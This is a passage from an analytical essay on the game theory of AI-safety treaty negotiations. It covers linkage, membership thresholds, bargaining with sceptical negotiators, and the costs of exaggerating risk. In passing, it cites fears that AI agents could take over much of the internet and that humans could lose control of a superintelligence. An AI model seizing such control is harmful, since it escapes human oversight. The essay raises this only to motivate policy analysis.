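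If she valued the trade deal at less than 20, she would refuse, and both sides would lose that deal too. She can also use the same tactic by making trade depend on the counterpart paying even more for AI safety. Linkage stops rewarding doubt only if the counterpart makes an existing benefit conditional. The European Union instead added a benefit when it agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization before Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and other governments could reasonably conclude that holding out had worked.

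A treaty can also take effect only when enough countries have joined. Suppose five countries are considering a safety programme. Joining costs a country 50, and each member's participation is worth 20 to each of the five. If everyone joins, each gains 50. A country that stays out while the other four join gains 80, so each is tempted to stay out. If the treaty needs all five signatures, a country that stays out gains nothing, so each does better by joining.

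But this rule gives a disbeliever a veto. If she believes in only two-fifths of the benefit, she expects to pay 50 for 40 under full membership, and she will not join without help. The other four would each give up as much as 50 to get her signature, or 200 in total. Under a rule that requires only four members, they could go ahead without her and gain 30 each, so they would pay her no more than 20 each, or 80 in total. The lower threshold limits what she can demand, but if the others decide not to pay, she gets the benefits free.

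Russia had bargaining power over the Kyoto Protocol because the other countries could not satisfy the treaty's membership rule without it. AI is even more concentrated than industrial emissions were. Tanner and colleagues cite the United Nations panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If a treaty measured membership by that computing power, any threshold above 25% would give Washington a veto. A well-chosen threshold can let a treaty take effect without a middle-sized country whose government is sceptical, but not without the United States.

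### Paying the price or going without

With the Chicken pay-offs, a counterpart that accepts the terms of a disbeliever who sees 4 points gains 10. If it insists on an even split, it gains 40 if she agrees and nothing if she walks away, so it should insist if it thinks the chance that she will give in is more than 25%. Holding firm works against a bluffer, who would give in, but it works against a sincere disbeliever only if somebody overrules her.

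Refusing becomes a worse gamble as the danger grows. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each side 2,000 instead of 1,000. By the same formula, the disbeliever pays nothing and the counterpart pays the whole 120, but the agreement is now worth 200 to the counterpart, so it gains 80. With an even split, it would gain 140. It should now insist on an even split only if the chance that the disbeliever will give in is more than 57%.

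Repeated dealings make refusal more attractive. In Schelling's version of the argument, a negotiator can tell the other side that a concession today would change what it expects of him in every later negotiation. Suppose similar agreements come up one after another, with some chance after each that no more will follow, perhaps because one country has won the race. The counterpart can accept 10 every time, or it can refuse until the other side sends someone who will split the cost evenly, and gain 40 every time from then on.

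| Refusals needed before the other side gives in | Refusing pays if the chance that each round is the last is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 24% |
| 10 | 13% |

Refusing to give a disbeliever better terms discourages disbelief only if someone on the other side learns from the refusals. A sincere disbeliever thinks she lost nothing when the talks failed, so the person who appointed her has to learn instead. A leader who sees the danger and sent a sceptic to get better terms will soon notice that the tactic has stopped working. If the leader, the advisers and the voters all doubt the danger, the counterpart could refuse indefinitely and nobody would learn from it.

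Other governments also learn from concessions. The counterpart gains 10 by accepting a disbeliever's terms, but it loses 30 if another partner that would have split the cost evenly then sends a disbeliever of its own. The concession is a mistake if it raises the chance of that loss by more than about 33 percentage points. If three such partners are watching, an increase of about 11 points for each would cancel the gain.

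The counterpart can make its refusals less drastic by dividing the agreement into parts. Schelling noted that few recipients of foreign aid believe a threat to end it altogether, because that would hurt both sides. They are more likely to believe a threat of a small cut for each small misuse of funds. Likewise, a counterpart that pays for most of an inspection programme could reduce its contribution a little each time the other side misses a payment. Schelling also recommended small steps for building trust. Two people who each promise $1 million to the Red Cross if the other gives the same may both be tempted to cheat, but if they take turns giving small sums, neither ever risks more than one small payment. In AI talks, an incident channel or a shared test could come before anything expensive.

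All of this takes time, which a counterpart that expects a catastrophe soon may not have. Anyone who shares Amodei's fear that AI agents could take over much of the internet within a year can't plan on many more rounds and should accept worse terms than someone who expects decades of bargaining. Americans who want AI laws face a similar choice, because holding out for a strong law means betting that Congress will pass one before it is needed. Democrats take control of Congress next year and may find some Republican allies, but legislation moves slowly and Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

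Even in a hurry, the counterpart should concede money before the substance of the agreement. Paying 90 for an agreement that works leaves it 10 better off. If the disbeliever also insisted on keeping inspectors out of data centres, the agreement might cut the risk by only 5 points. The counterpart would be paying 90 for a benefit of 50, and would look safer than it was.

### Alarm, accusation and the counterpart's own beliefs

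A counterpart that cannot persuade a disbeliever may be tempted to overstate its estimate of the danger. In the invented agreement, this would backfire because claiming a benefit of 120 instead of 100 would raise its payment from 90 to 100, the agreement's full value to it.

Exaggerating a risk also damages the warner's credibility if nothing happens. Five quiet years do little to discredit an honest estimate of a 30% chance over that period. If the warner had inflated it to 90%, a listener who began evenly split between that figure and a doubter's 5% would end up only about 10% confident in the warner's figure. That record would make the next warning less credible, even if it were accurate.

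Exaggerating the danger may also strengthen the disbelief it is meant to overcome, although the record of AI talks offers only hints of this. In September, Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Anyone who already sees warnings as a tactic will treat one proven exaggeration as confirmation. A frightening estimate is different if the speaker believes it and can explain it. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and lowering that figure to sound moderate would also mislead people.

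Warnings from the doubter's own side may be harder to dismiss. Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown, but in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field, as VOA reports. A worried government might do better to arrange for another country's sceptical minister to hear from engineers in her own country than to send its own engineers.

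Accusing a negotiator of self-deception is likely to make things worse. The accusation may be false, and would be hard to prove even if true. It also leaves her without a face-saving way to change position, because any later concession would look like a confession. Most of the measures described here work without anyone having to establish whether either side has deceived itself. Both delegations can list the weaknesses in their own case, take part in the same tests and accept contingent terms.

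The counterpart can also hold firm without reaching a verdict. Doing so does no harm if the doubter is right, because both sides are better off without an agreement that cuts the risk by only 4 points. The counterpart loses from refusing only if its own estimate is correct, which is a good reason to examine that estimate as carefully as hers.

The counterpart can use the signs that help to show whether a sceptical negotiator is sincere to check whether it has judged the danger fairly itself. It can ask whether it chose only advisers who were already alarmed, whether it spends money at home as though it believed its own figures, and whether it would accept a bet on a smaller incident at the odds it quotes to others. Officials who have spent years warning about AI have had as much practice at arguing one side as any sceptic, and the students who knew about the bias still thought that only their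 opponents had it.

An honest answer can change what the counterpart should pay. Suppose the counterpart concludes that there is a one in six chance that the disbeliever is right and the agreement is worth 40, and a five in six chance that it is worth 100. It should then value the agreement at 90. If it paid the 90 that the disbeliever had asked for, it would expect to gain nothing.
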